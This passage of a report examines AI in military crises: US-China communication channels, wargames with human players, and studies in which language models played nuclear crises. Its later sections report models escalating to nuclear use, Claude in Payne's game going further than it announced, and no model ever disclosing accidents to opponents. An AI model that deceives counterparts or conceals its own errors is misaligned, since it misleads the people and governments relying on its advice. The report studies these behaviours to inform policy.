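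The channel could still matter for cyber incidents, where a commercial agent might look like a military attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considered it a step in the right direction. But he did not see how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into its sensitive infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A quick call saying "our company's agent did this by itself" would be hard to believe, because a government using such an agent as cover would say the same thing. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. That protection would make it harder to give the other side evidence it could check.

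Both governments had promised a further round of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, and discussed AI. Afterwards, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but no details followed, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a human. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. It says Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but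 it does not mention military operations. Taken literally, Bessent's version would cover the incident in the strait, where A's vessel fired without waiting for approval. But his reported remarks did not define involvement, and A could argue that an officer watching the feed was enough.

A round of the dialogue is separate from a meeting of presidents. On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and were still preparing it under the trade mechanism. No other source gives that date. On 19 November China's commerce ministry described recent and coming trade meetings without mentioning the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, but it was answering a question about trade. It is unclear whether the round took place, and there is no sign that the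 governments have agreed when to use the channel or whom to contact.

### The defence talks of November 2026

The two militaries have a separate Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, which is closer to what A and B would need. It met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official responsible for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side.

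Reports differ on how often this group has met. UA.News called this its first meeting, but China's Ministry of National Defense (2026) called it the fourth. The American statement, as carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), gave no number but described the meeting as "annual", which also implies earlier ones. The Chinese ministry's count is more reliable because it took part in the talks. UA.News probably made the mistake because this was the first such meeting since the September summit, which its article also reports. The two militaries held a first round of crisis communication talks in October 2020, so if this is the same group, the talks may be intended to be annual but have not taken place every year.

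The results were modest. The Americans said both sides agreed that practical communication measures are important and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese said the two sides talked about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither statement mentions AI or uncrewed systems, or announces a new communication line.

In September the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither government had announced its completion when the working group met. Contacts between commanders have also improved. In August the American admiral in charge of forces in the Pacific met the Chinese general whose command faces Taiwan, the first such meeting in person in two years. At a summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin in November,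 Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms among the three countries, according to Global Times.

The memorandum would be most useful if it named the officers who must answer, set a time limit for a first reply and let those officers send a holding message without asking their leaders. It could also commit both sides to keep the line open during political disputes. China would probably find that promise the hardest to make, because it has suspended military contacts to punish the United States. But if either side closes the line during disputes, it is likely to be closed when one of A's vessels opens fire.

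## What have wargames with human players shown?

Governments can't provoke a crisis to test a hotline or a one-mile rule. The closest substitute is a wargame, a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Researchers have used wargames to study drones, AI and nuclear command systems. We can learn a fair amount from them about how people reason in a crisis, but much less about how often a crisis would become a war.

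### How a wargame runs

The US Naval War College began using wargames in 1886, according to Andrew Reddie's slides for ISODARCO (2024), an Italian school on arms control. Admiral Chester Nimitz later credited its games with predicting every Japanese tactic of the Pacific War except kamikaze attacks. During the Cold War, RAND and the Pentagon also developed political games, in which players tried to fight a limited war without starting a nuclear one. Thomas Schelling helped design some of them.

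Designers first write a scenario, usually leaving out facts that real leaders would also lack. In its briefing for a 2023 game about Taiwan, for example, the Hoover Institution (2023), a research centre at Stanford University, told players only that a Chinese exercise "appears to simulate" an invasion.

The players then form teams. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, told The Record that she usually puts four to six people in a group and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister. In some games, a Blue team plays one state and a Red team plays its rival, and each responds to the other. In others, every team plays the same state and faces the same scripted events.

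In each move of a game, the teams read about the latest events, argue about what to do and hand in their decisions. A control group then decides what happens next, a step wargamers call adjudication. It may use dice and tables of weapon performance, or its own judgement. If B's team orders a ship to fire on A's patrol vessel, the control group decides whether the shot hits and what A's team learns about it. These rulings can shape the whole game, since A's team may respond very differently if the shell misses the vessel and kills people on a fishing boat.

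After the game, the players explain their choices in a debrief. Two teams may both have held fire, one because it believed its opponent's apology and the other because it was waiting for more ships, and a policymaker would draw opposite lessons from those two games.

### Games that teach, explore or test

Some wargames are meant to teach. *Designing A Strange Game* (Worman, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a nuclear wargame that RAND built because interest in and knowledge of nuclear war had declined in the Pentagon and elsewhere. A teaching game can succeed even if nothing like its scenario ever happens.

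Other games are exploratory. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) designed its *Game of Drones* to find out how different countries and groups might use drones and how others might respond. Such games can reveal dangers that nobody had thought of, but not how likely those dangers are.

To test a hypothesis, researchers have to run the same game many times, changing only one thing, but most wargames are played only once. If two different games end differently, the cause could be the scenario, the players or the control group.

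A game built for one purpose may also be poorly suited to another. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games about combat near Taiwan to answer questions about deterrence or escalation. Designers of a combat game need facts such as a missile's range, while designers of an escalation game need to know what leaders fear and what they would accept, which leaders often hide.

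### The RAND game about "thinking machines"

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study that included a wargame. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all relied heavily on AI and uncrewed systems. Later that year the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, described the game move by move.

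In the wargame, China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack achieved little because the carrier was not very modern. China only watched as the United States and Japan then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy.

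China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

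Much of this was inadvertent escalation. China could regard an uncrewed ship and uncrewed aircraft as low-risk targets because nobody would die, but its opponents saw a pattern of attacks that they had to stop.

RAND suggested that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, as on China's side. But the more cautious side also lost the initiative and had to retreat, much like the restrained side in the simple model of two states reacting to each other. A government that overlooked this disadvantage might adopt the safer posture without preparing for it.

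RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This is weak evidence about real machines because human players can't act at machine speed. Someone has to decide what the fast systems would have done, so the result partly reflects what the players and designers already expected. This was also only one game, and different players might have ignored the destroyer or spared the submarine. The game is most useful as a detailed example of how two sides can misread each other's machines.

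### Does losing a drone lead to less retaliation?

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran nearly identical wargames in which a rival shoots down an aircraft. He told some groups that the aircraft had a crew and others that it was a drone, as he explained in *War on the Rocks*. The players were national security professionals, and he checked the results with a separate survey experiment (Lin-Greenberg 2022, *Wargame of Drones*).

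The groups that lost a drone escalated less. The scenarios otherwise matched, so this result is better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the RAND game.

A real case fits the result. On 20 June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. So the absence of a crew probably mattered, but the United States still came very close to attacking.

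However, the games did not measure how often drones are lost, and Lin-Greenberg says in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that leaders are more willing to send them into disputes. If more aircraft are shot down as a result, a lower risk of retaliation per loss need not mean a lower risk overall. As a hypothetical example, suppose a government would retaliate for 50% of lost crewed aircraft but only 20% of lost drones. Ten crewed losses would lead to five retaliations, while three times as many drone losses would lead to six.

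The RAND game suggests another limit of games about a single shootdown, which can't show how players react as losses accumulate. In the RAND game, China's opponents tolerated some losses of uncrewed systems, then responded to the accumulated losses by sinking a crewed submarine.

In the strait, an uncrewed patrol vessel fired first and hit a crewed ship, so Lin-Greenberg's result gives B's leaders no reason to stay calm. The result matters more if B retaliates by sinking the patrol vessel, because A's leaders should then find it easier to stop there than if B had sunk a crewed ship.

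### Fear of a hacked nuclear command system

The largest of these studies is about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. A leader who suspects that hackers could block a launch order might fire early, while orders still get through. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this possibility in a wargame with 580 players. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might have a weakness, and some had a way to break into their rival's.

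The researchers compared three hypotheses. Uncertainty about the technology might make players strike first, or it might make them more careful. Or a team that was certain its cyber weapon would work might feel safe enough to attack the other side's nuclear forces.

Players who worried about their own systems were not immediately inclined to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was the more serious danger, because teams with a way into the rival's system were drawn towards aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Teams with a possible weakness in their own systems were also more inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, though both are dangerous.

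Given this result, a government that only tried to reassure its rival would be addressing the smaller part of the problem. It would also need to make its own commanders less sure that a cyberattack would work. The evidence is fairly strong by the standards of wargaming, though the researchers call the design "quasi-experimental". The sample is also effectively smaller than 580, because players on the same team influence each other and each team counts as roughly one observation. With four to six players per team, there would be about 97 to 145 teams.

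Studies of AI itself have found smaller effects. In early 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* project randomly gave experienced players different information about how far a rival had built AI into its national security system. This made no observable difference to the players' strategies. The effect may be small, or the study may have had too few games to detect it. Experts at a workshop described in the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concluded that escalation in their scenarios depended more on the choice of target, the damage and the casualties than on whether a weapon used AI.

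Both exercises are consistent with the fear that an accident could be mistaken for a deliberate attack, because a government may not care how many AI systems its rival has until one of those systems opens fire.

### The Hoover game of autumn 2025

A Hoover game did include such an accident. The journalist Joshua Keating played it in Washington in autumn 2025 with political staffers from both parties and China specialists, and described it in Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026).

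Keating's group played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who advise President Xi. The scenario began in May 2026, when the United States announced a package of missiles for Taiwan. China responded with large military exercises, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier to lead its own exercises with Australia and Japan. Then a Chinese maritime militia fired on an American helicopter, but nobody was hurt.

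The commander of the Chinese ships now asked for permission to switch on a new AI hub. The hub could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. It had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group agreed to use it, but only if a human gave the final order to fire.

A few days later the hub malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some of the people aboard. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that the United States was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

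The designers scripted the accident, so we can't use the game to estimate how likely a real one is. We also can't use it to judge whether human approval would have prevented the accident, since the designers had the hub fire even though the players had required approval. But scripting is useful for research because, if every group faces the same accident, differences in what they do next come from the players rather than the control group.

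All the groups kept a human in the loop, even as the crisis got worse. This supports the view that people are reluctant to give up control over killing. Yet players in the RAND game changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, and the American and Japanese side put its missile defences on full autonomy. The games differed in too many ways for us to know why their results differed. One possible explanation is that players will let a machine shoot down missiles but not fire at ships.

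The groups' caution may also have offered less protection than they thought. If the hub wrongly assessed 5% of the ships and aircraft it detected, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in a day with 40 contacts would be about 87%. The person giving the final order would then have to spot the mistake, perhaps within seconds, while relying on the same screen.

Keating's article is a journalist's account of one session and doesn't give the number of groups or any statistics. Schneider has run related games for several years, and she told him that the scenario has come to feel "a little bit less like science fiction".

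### The CNAS workshop on guardrails

Most of these games were designed to study how a technology changes a crisis. In 2023, CNAS held a workshop that also covered how rules might change one. The philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge had given CNAS $100,000 to study confidence-building measures for autonomous systems and had advised another fund to give $100,000 for the workshop. A Founders Pledge staff member attended the workshop and wrote the organisation's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*.

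The participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomats and AI experts. They first discussed a draft paper that compared possible rules with existing agreements in detail. For instance, the rules of behaviour that the United States and China agreed in 2014 define a military vessel by referring to two other documents, and the resulting definition seems to exclude uncrewed vessels. If so, the rules don't cover encounters between one country's crewed ships and the other's drones.

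Schneider then ran a scenario set in 2030. China holds live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides deploy large numbers of autonomous systems. Each group had to imagine how the crisis would develop if a different set of confidence-building measures had been in place beforehand.

Breaking Defense (2024) reported that participants in what appears to be the same exercise concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China refused to join, or joined and then broke the rules. This is plausible, since a state's own rules can prevent accidents without a rival's help.

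The workshop was a weak test, though. The players had just spent hours discussing a paper in favour of such rules, at an event whose funders hoped to promote them. They also imagined how events would unfold instead of playing against an opponent who might exploit the rules. It's therefore better to treat the conclusion as informed expert opinion. The workshop was more useful for finding gaps in the draft, which was its main purpose.

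### How far can we trust the results?

Few wargames have enough teams to separate a real effect from luck. Suppose seven teams play with a new rule and seven without it, and two of the first group retaliate compared with four of the second. Even if the rule had no effect, chance would divide the six retaliating teams at least this unevenly about 59% of the time.

The players are also rarely the people who would decide in a real crisis. Reddie's slides list the difference between elite and ordinary players as an open question. The difference may matter, because British MPs and members of the public reacted differently to the same automated nuclear threat in survey experiments. Former officials are probably better stand-ins for leaders than students are, but they don't have to face voters or rivals in their own party after the game.

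Wargame players don't lose real friends or ships. Keating's fellow players considered the risk of war in a conference room with coffee and bagels. Anger and exhaustion might make real leaders more aggressive than players, but knowing that the deaths would be real might make them more careful. We don't know which effect is stronger, so we can't simply adjust the results in one direction.

Games may also encourage people to act, because players have given up a day to take part, the scenario starts in the middle of a crisis, and waiting can feel like a wasted move. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game in which Chinese ships blocked help for a broken-down American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. The human team playing American officials escalated, while a language model given the same crisis played defensively. This was only one game, and we can't tell whether the setting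 or the people caused the difference. The 580 players in the nuclear command study did not rush to strike first, which is evidence against a simple urge to escalate.

Whoever pays for a game usually decides what it is about. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, ran an exercise on nuclear war over Taiwan to look for gaps in American capabilities. It found "acute" shortages of precision weapons and shorter-range nuclear weapons. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) drew on 15 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In those games, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was about to fail, and American diplomacy did much more to prevent their use than nuclear brinkmanship did. Both findings could be true, but a game designed to look for gaps in weaponry is more likely to lead to recommendations to buy weapons.

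These problems matter less when researchers compare two versions of the same game. If players are too eager to act, they should be too eager in both versions, so the difference between the versions may still be informative. Lin-Greenberg's finding that drones led to less escalation is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how often his players escalated.

### What games can do for policy

A single game can be enough to reveal a problem. Suppose players representing country A's navy, defence ministry and foreign ministry sit in separate rooms and are told that a patrol vessel has opened fire. If the navy and the defence ministry each think the other must order the remaining vessels to hold fire, the game has revealed a gap in A's chain of command.

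A game can also rehearse the use of a hotline. Country A could time its own staff at night, with a leader who is hard to reach and contradictory data, and use the results to replace the invented figures in its time budget. It could do most of this without Country B, because most of the delay occurs inside A's own government. A joint exercise would still be useful to check that somebody in B's capital answers.

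Finding out whether a rule changes decisions requires a proper experiment, and few governments have paid for one. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and other funders to support many more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk while there is still time to shape policy.

### A test with the patrol vessel

Suppose A and B are deciding whether to require a duty officer to send a holding message as soon as headquarters learns of a shot.

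Each team has five players, preferably former officials and officers, who act as B's government. Every team reads the same briefing, in which A's vessel has fired on one of B's ships and killed sailors. The organisers assign teams at random to one of two versions. The holding message arrives after 15 minutes of game time in one version, while A's first message arrives after 50 in the other. The rest of the script is identical, and the organisers write down in advance what they will measure.

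The main outcome is whether the team orders an attack on A's forces within the first 90 minutes of game time. The organisers also privately ask each player how likely the shot was to have been an accident. If the message changes players' decisions but not these estimates, it may have worked only by giving them a reason to wait.

The number of games needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. The table shows how many games give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that 60% of teams attack without the rule.

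| Teams that attack with the rule | Games per version | Total games | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 46 | 230 |
| 30% | 42 | 84 | 420 |
| 45% | 173 | 346 | 1,730 |

Detecting a halving of attacks, from 60% to 30%, would therefore take 84 games and 420 players, fewer people than took part in the nuclear command study. The rule might well have a smaller effect, which a test of that size could easily miss.

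The organisers should also check whether the rule makes B too trusting. They could add two versions in which A planned the attack and its ships keep moving into firing positions, one with the holding message and one without. A good rule would make teams less likely to attack after an accident without making them slower to defend themselves against a real assault. At 42 games per version, all four versions would take 168 games and 840 players.

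Even a clear result would apply only to this scenario and these players. If the message made no difference in the game, A and B would have reason to revise it before relying on it in the strait. If it worked, they would still need to repeat the test with other players and a different incident. Finding hundreds of experienced people for each round would be slow and expensive, which makes using language models as players tempting.

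## What do simulations with language models show?

League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that language models, unlike human players, can play hundreds of games within hours. The models also produce written reasons for every move. In many of these games they threatened or used nuclear weapons, which led to alarming headlines. The results matter because armed forces already use language models in systems such as Maven. But the results are much weaker evidence of how a president or an admiral would act than of how the models behave.

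### The first simulations

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations, all played by copies of one language model. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to a policy brief from HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). No people played the same game, so the study couldn't show whether human leaders would have done better.

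Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison the same year. National security experts and language models faced a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait, with no nuclear options. American forces had a new autonomous weapon, which misfired in fully automatic mode and caused Chinese casualties. The players then had to recommend a response. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. This accident closely resembles the one in the hypothetical strait, but developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

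### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had far more warheads and the other a much larger army.

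In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and separately chose what it actually did. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice first. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a score, up to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

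Payne could measure deception because the simulation separated announcements from actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it. A government that followed advice from a model that behaved this way could build trust in its hotline messages during small incidents and then exploit it in a serious one.

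Eight of the 30 available actions involved some kind of concession, but no model picked one in more than 650 choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from warnings to strikes.

### How many games went nuclear?

The table gives Payne's percentages as counts. Each model has 14 results, 12 from games against rivals and two from the game in which it played both sides.

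| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Accounts of the study disagree about whether tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games or about 75%. Payne's text gives 95%, or 20 of the 21 games, counting a game if either side used tactical nuclear weapons. The table gives 76%, or 32 of 42 results, because it counts each side separately. For the share of games that went nuclear, 95% is the right figure to start from. The share of games in which at least one side reached the level of a strategic threat is also 76%.

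The 95% figure may still be slightly too high. The category "tactical use or above" includes two actions that only threaten strategic attack, so a side that only made such a threat counts as having used nuclear weapons. Payne reports three strategic threats made before either side had used tactical nuclear weapons. If each of those games ended without a nuclear strike, the true share of games with nuclear use would be 17 of 21, or 81%. The share therefore probably lies between 81% and 95%.

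Counting by game also hides how rarely the models chose nuclear use on any given turn. Of the 616 choices they made before the final turn of each game, Payne lists 28 at the tactical level or above, which is less than 5%. But even a small chance each turn can make nuclear use likely over a long crisis. If each side had an independent 5% chance of choosing it each turn, at least one side would do so in about 81% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length.

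### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six results and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight results and won six games. Its median peak score rose from 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which lies between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline, partly because it kept predicting that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

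The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy wanted to overthrow the player's government and "all options" had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a race for mineral deposits, where the instructions didn't mention nuclear weapons, only that the winner at turn 15 would take everything.

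A model that gives calm advice in an ordinary test could therefore give very different advice after an ultimatum, when a government would have the least time to question it.

### Accidents that no model admitted

Payne's game included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, depending on how much risk of miscalculation the model had reported. The game revealed the accident only to the side that had it, while the opponent saw just the more extreme action.

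Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The instructions invited the models to consider telling their opponents about the accidents, but none ever did. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and as evidence of an aggressive or unreliable character.

Two of the three strategic nuclear wars happened because of this rule. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and an accident raised it one step to all-out attack. In the other, it chose a campaign of tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident raised that three steps. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told to fear a first strike.

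These wars can't be used to estimate how often real accidents would start a nuclear war, because Payne invented the accident rate. The silence after the accidents is more informative, because an adviser that recommended silence after the shot in the strait would make A look almost certainly guilty. However, the game did not directly reward honesty, and an unproven claim that it was an accident would have persuaded opponents only a little. A model might give different advice if it could offer to share logs.

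### The same question, five times

Payne's 21 games show how a crisis can develop over many turns, but they are too few for precise comparisons. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, instead tested eight models with single questions about nuclear policy. The models gave about 380,000 answers in all to their benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario, a model advises one of nine nuclear-armed states. It can recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked every model each question five times and shuffled the options each time.

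The share of escalation answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

The advice was also inconsistent. On average, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions.

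| Model | Questions on which all five answers agreed | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question. An officer who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation. If five officers each ask once, there is a 67% chance that at least one will see it. Staff could then disagree about what to do simply because they got different answers from the same software.

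A consistent model isn't necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The models' answers depended more on which state they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a model may be reflecting that policy rather than prejudice. Adding sentences that described the state's survival as at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response significantly increased the share of nuclear answers in three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

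The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often. Models must also choose from fixed options, which leave out much of what a government would do in a real crisis, such as asking for more information, consulting an ally or sending the rival a private message.

### Advice that changes with the language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests whether a model's advice depends on the language of the question. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in a crisis with Beta, which has none and can't retaliate. The scenario begins after nine rounds of rising tension, and the model chooses only the final move. Launching a nuclear strike guarantees victory in every version, but in one version Alpha is far ahead and would win without it.

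Each figure in the table is the percentage of about 30 runs in which the model chose to launch.

| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Level with Beta | 93% | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
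| Winning easily | 40% | 0% | 53% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Using Japanese made a large difference only for models that were already less likely to launch in English.

A poor translation might have caused the difference, so Touchent ran another test with Claude Sonnet. He kept the question in English but told the model to write its analysis in Japanese. Launches fell from 93% to 37%, which suggests the language of the analysis matters more than the language of the question. The instructions never mentioned civilians or morality, but the Japanese analyses often did. In English, too, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where its analysis contained moral terms, compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't. This doesn't prove that the moral terms caused the restraint, since the model produced its analysis and its decision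 together.

The scenario is far from a real crisis. It removes any fear of retaliation and states that the model's leaders expect it to win. It also presents the decision as a move in an academic game, because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Still, it shows that testing only in English isn't enough. If A and B used the same model in different languages, they could get different advice about the same event.

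### Why do the models escalate?

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) blames the models' escalation on their training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a limited nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the public record. A model trained on this material would have seen many more arguments for escalating than for backing down.

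League and Dawson, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect instead that the escalation comes from how the games are set up. They had models play two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided both war and demonstrations. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

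League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that so few runs can't settle the question. Unlike in Payne's games, their players could write any move instead of choosing from a list, and at first they had no assigned goal. Either difference might explain why the early games stayed calmer than Payne's.

The other studies offer some support for both explanations. GPT-5.2 took part in three of them, and its behavior clearly depended a great deal on the setting. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers in the benchmark, reached nuclear use in one of six results in Payne's open-ended games, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game. In Payne's game, forceful moves gained territory and territory decided the winner, so a model that tried to win had a reason to escalate. This may also explain why no model made a concession.

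But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behave differently under the same rules. In Touchent's English version, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when Alpha was level or ahead, while GPT-5.2 always did. The effect of switching to Japanese also fits the idea that training text matters, since the switch changed the associations of the words but not the rules.

Payne suggests that people's ratings of GPT-5.2's answers, which developers use to adjust the model, may also have taught it to avoid aggressive advice until defeat looked certain. Payne can't prove this, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the model's training.

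League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate some of these causes. It would use one version of one model in one scenario. The model would choose from a list of moves in half the runs and choose freely in the other half. Within each half, it would receive a goal in some runs and set its own in others. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, split evenly, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect if assigning a goal raised nuclear use from 42% to 58%. It would cost far less than a comparable test with human players, but the result would apply only to that model and scenario until others repeated the experiment.

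The answer determines who can fix the problem. If the goal causes escalation, a navy can reduce the danger by changing its instructions to the model, for example by asking how to end an incident safely rather than how to win control of the strait. If the training text causes it, the navy depends more on the developer or has to choose a different model.

### Can users make a model more cautious?

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested changes that users can make without retraining a model. It ran Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, in the neutral starting scenario from Rivera's study. The researchers expected this model to escalate more readily than the larger ones in that study.

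They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They also gave the model a summary of how escalation works, drawn from a RAND review written for military planners, and asked it to write down its private thoughts about strategy. In one version of this request, they asked how to balance its objectives while avoiding unwanted reactions from an adversary, and in another they asked specifically about de-escalation.

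A navy could order changes like these within a day and at almost no cost. It would first need to test them on its own system, because a small model's response does not reliably predict how a much larger one will behave.

Asking a model to think first may also not be enough. Payne's models had to assess the situation before every move. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn. In Touchent's study, telling Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English raised launches from 40% to 93%. But neither instruction was about how to calm the crisis, so what a model has to think about may matter more than whether it thinks first.

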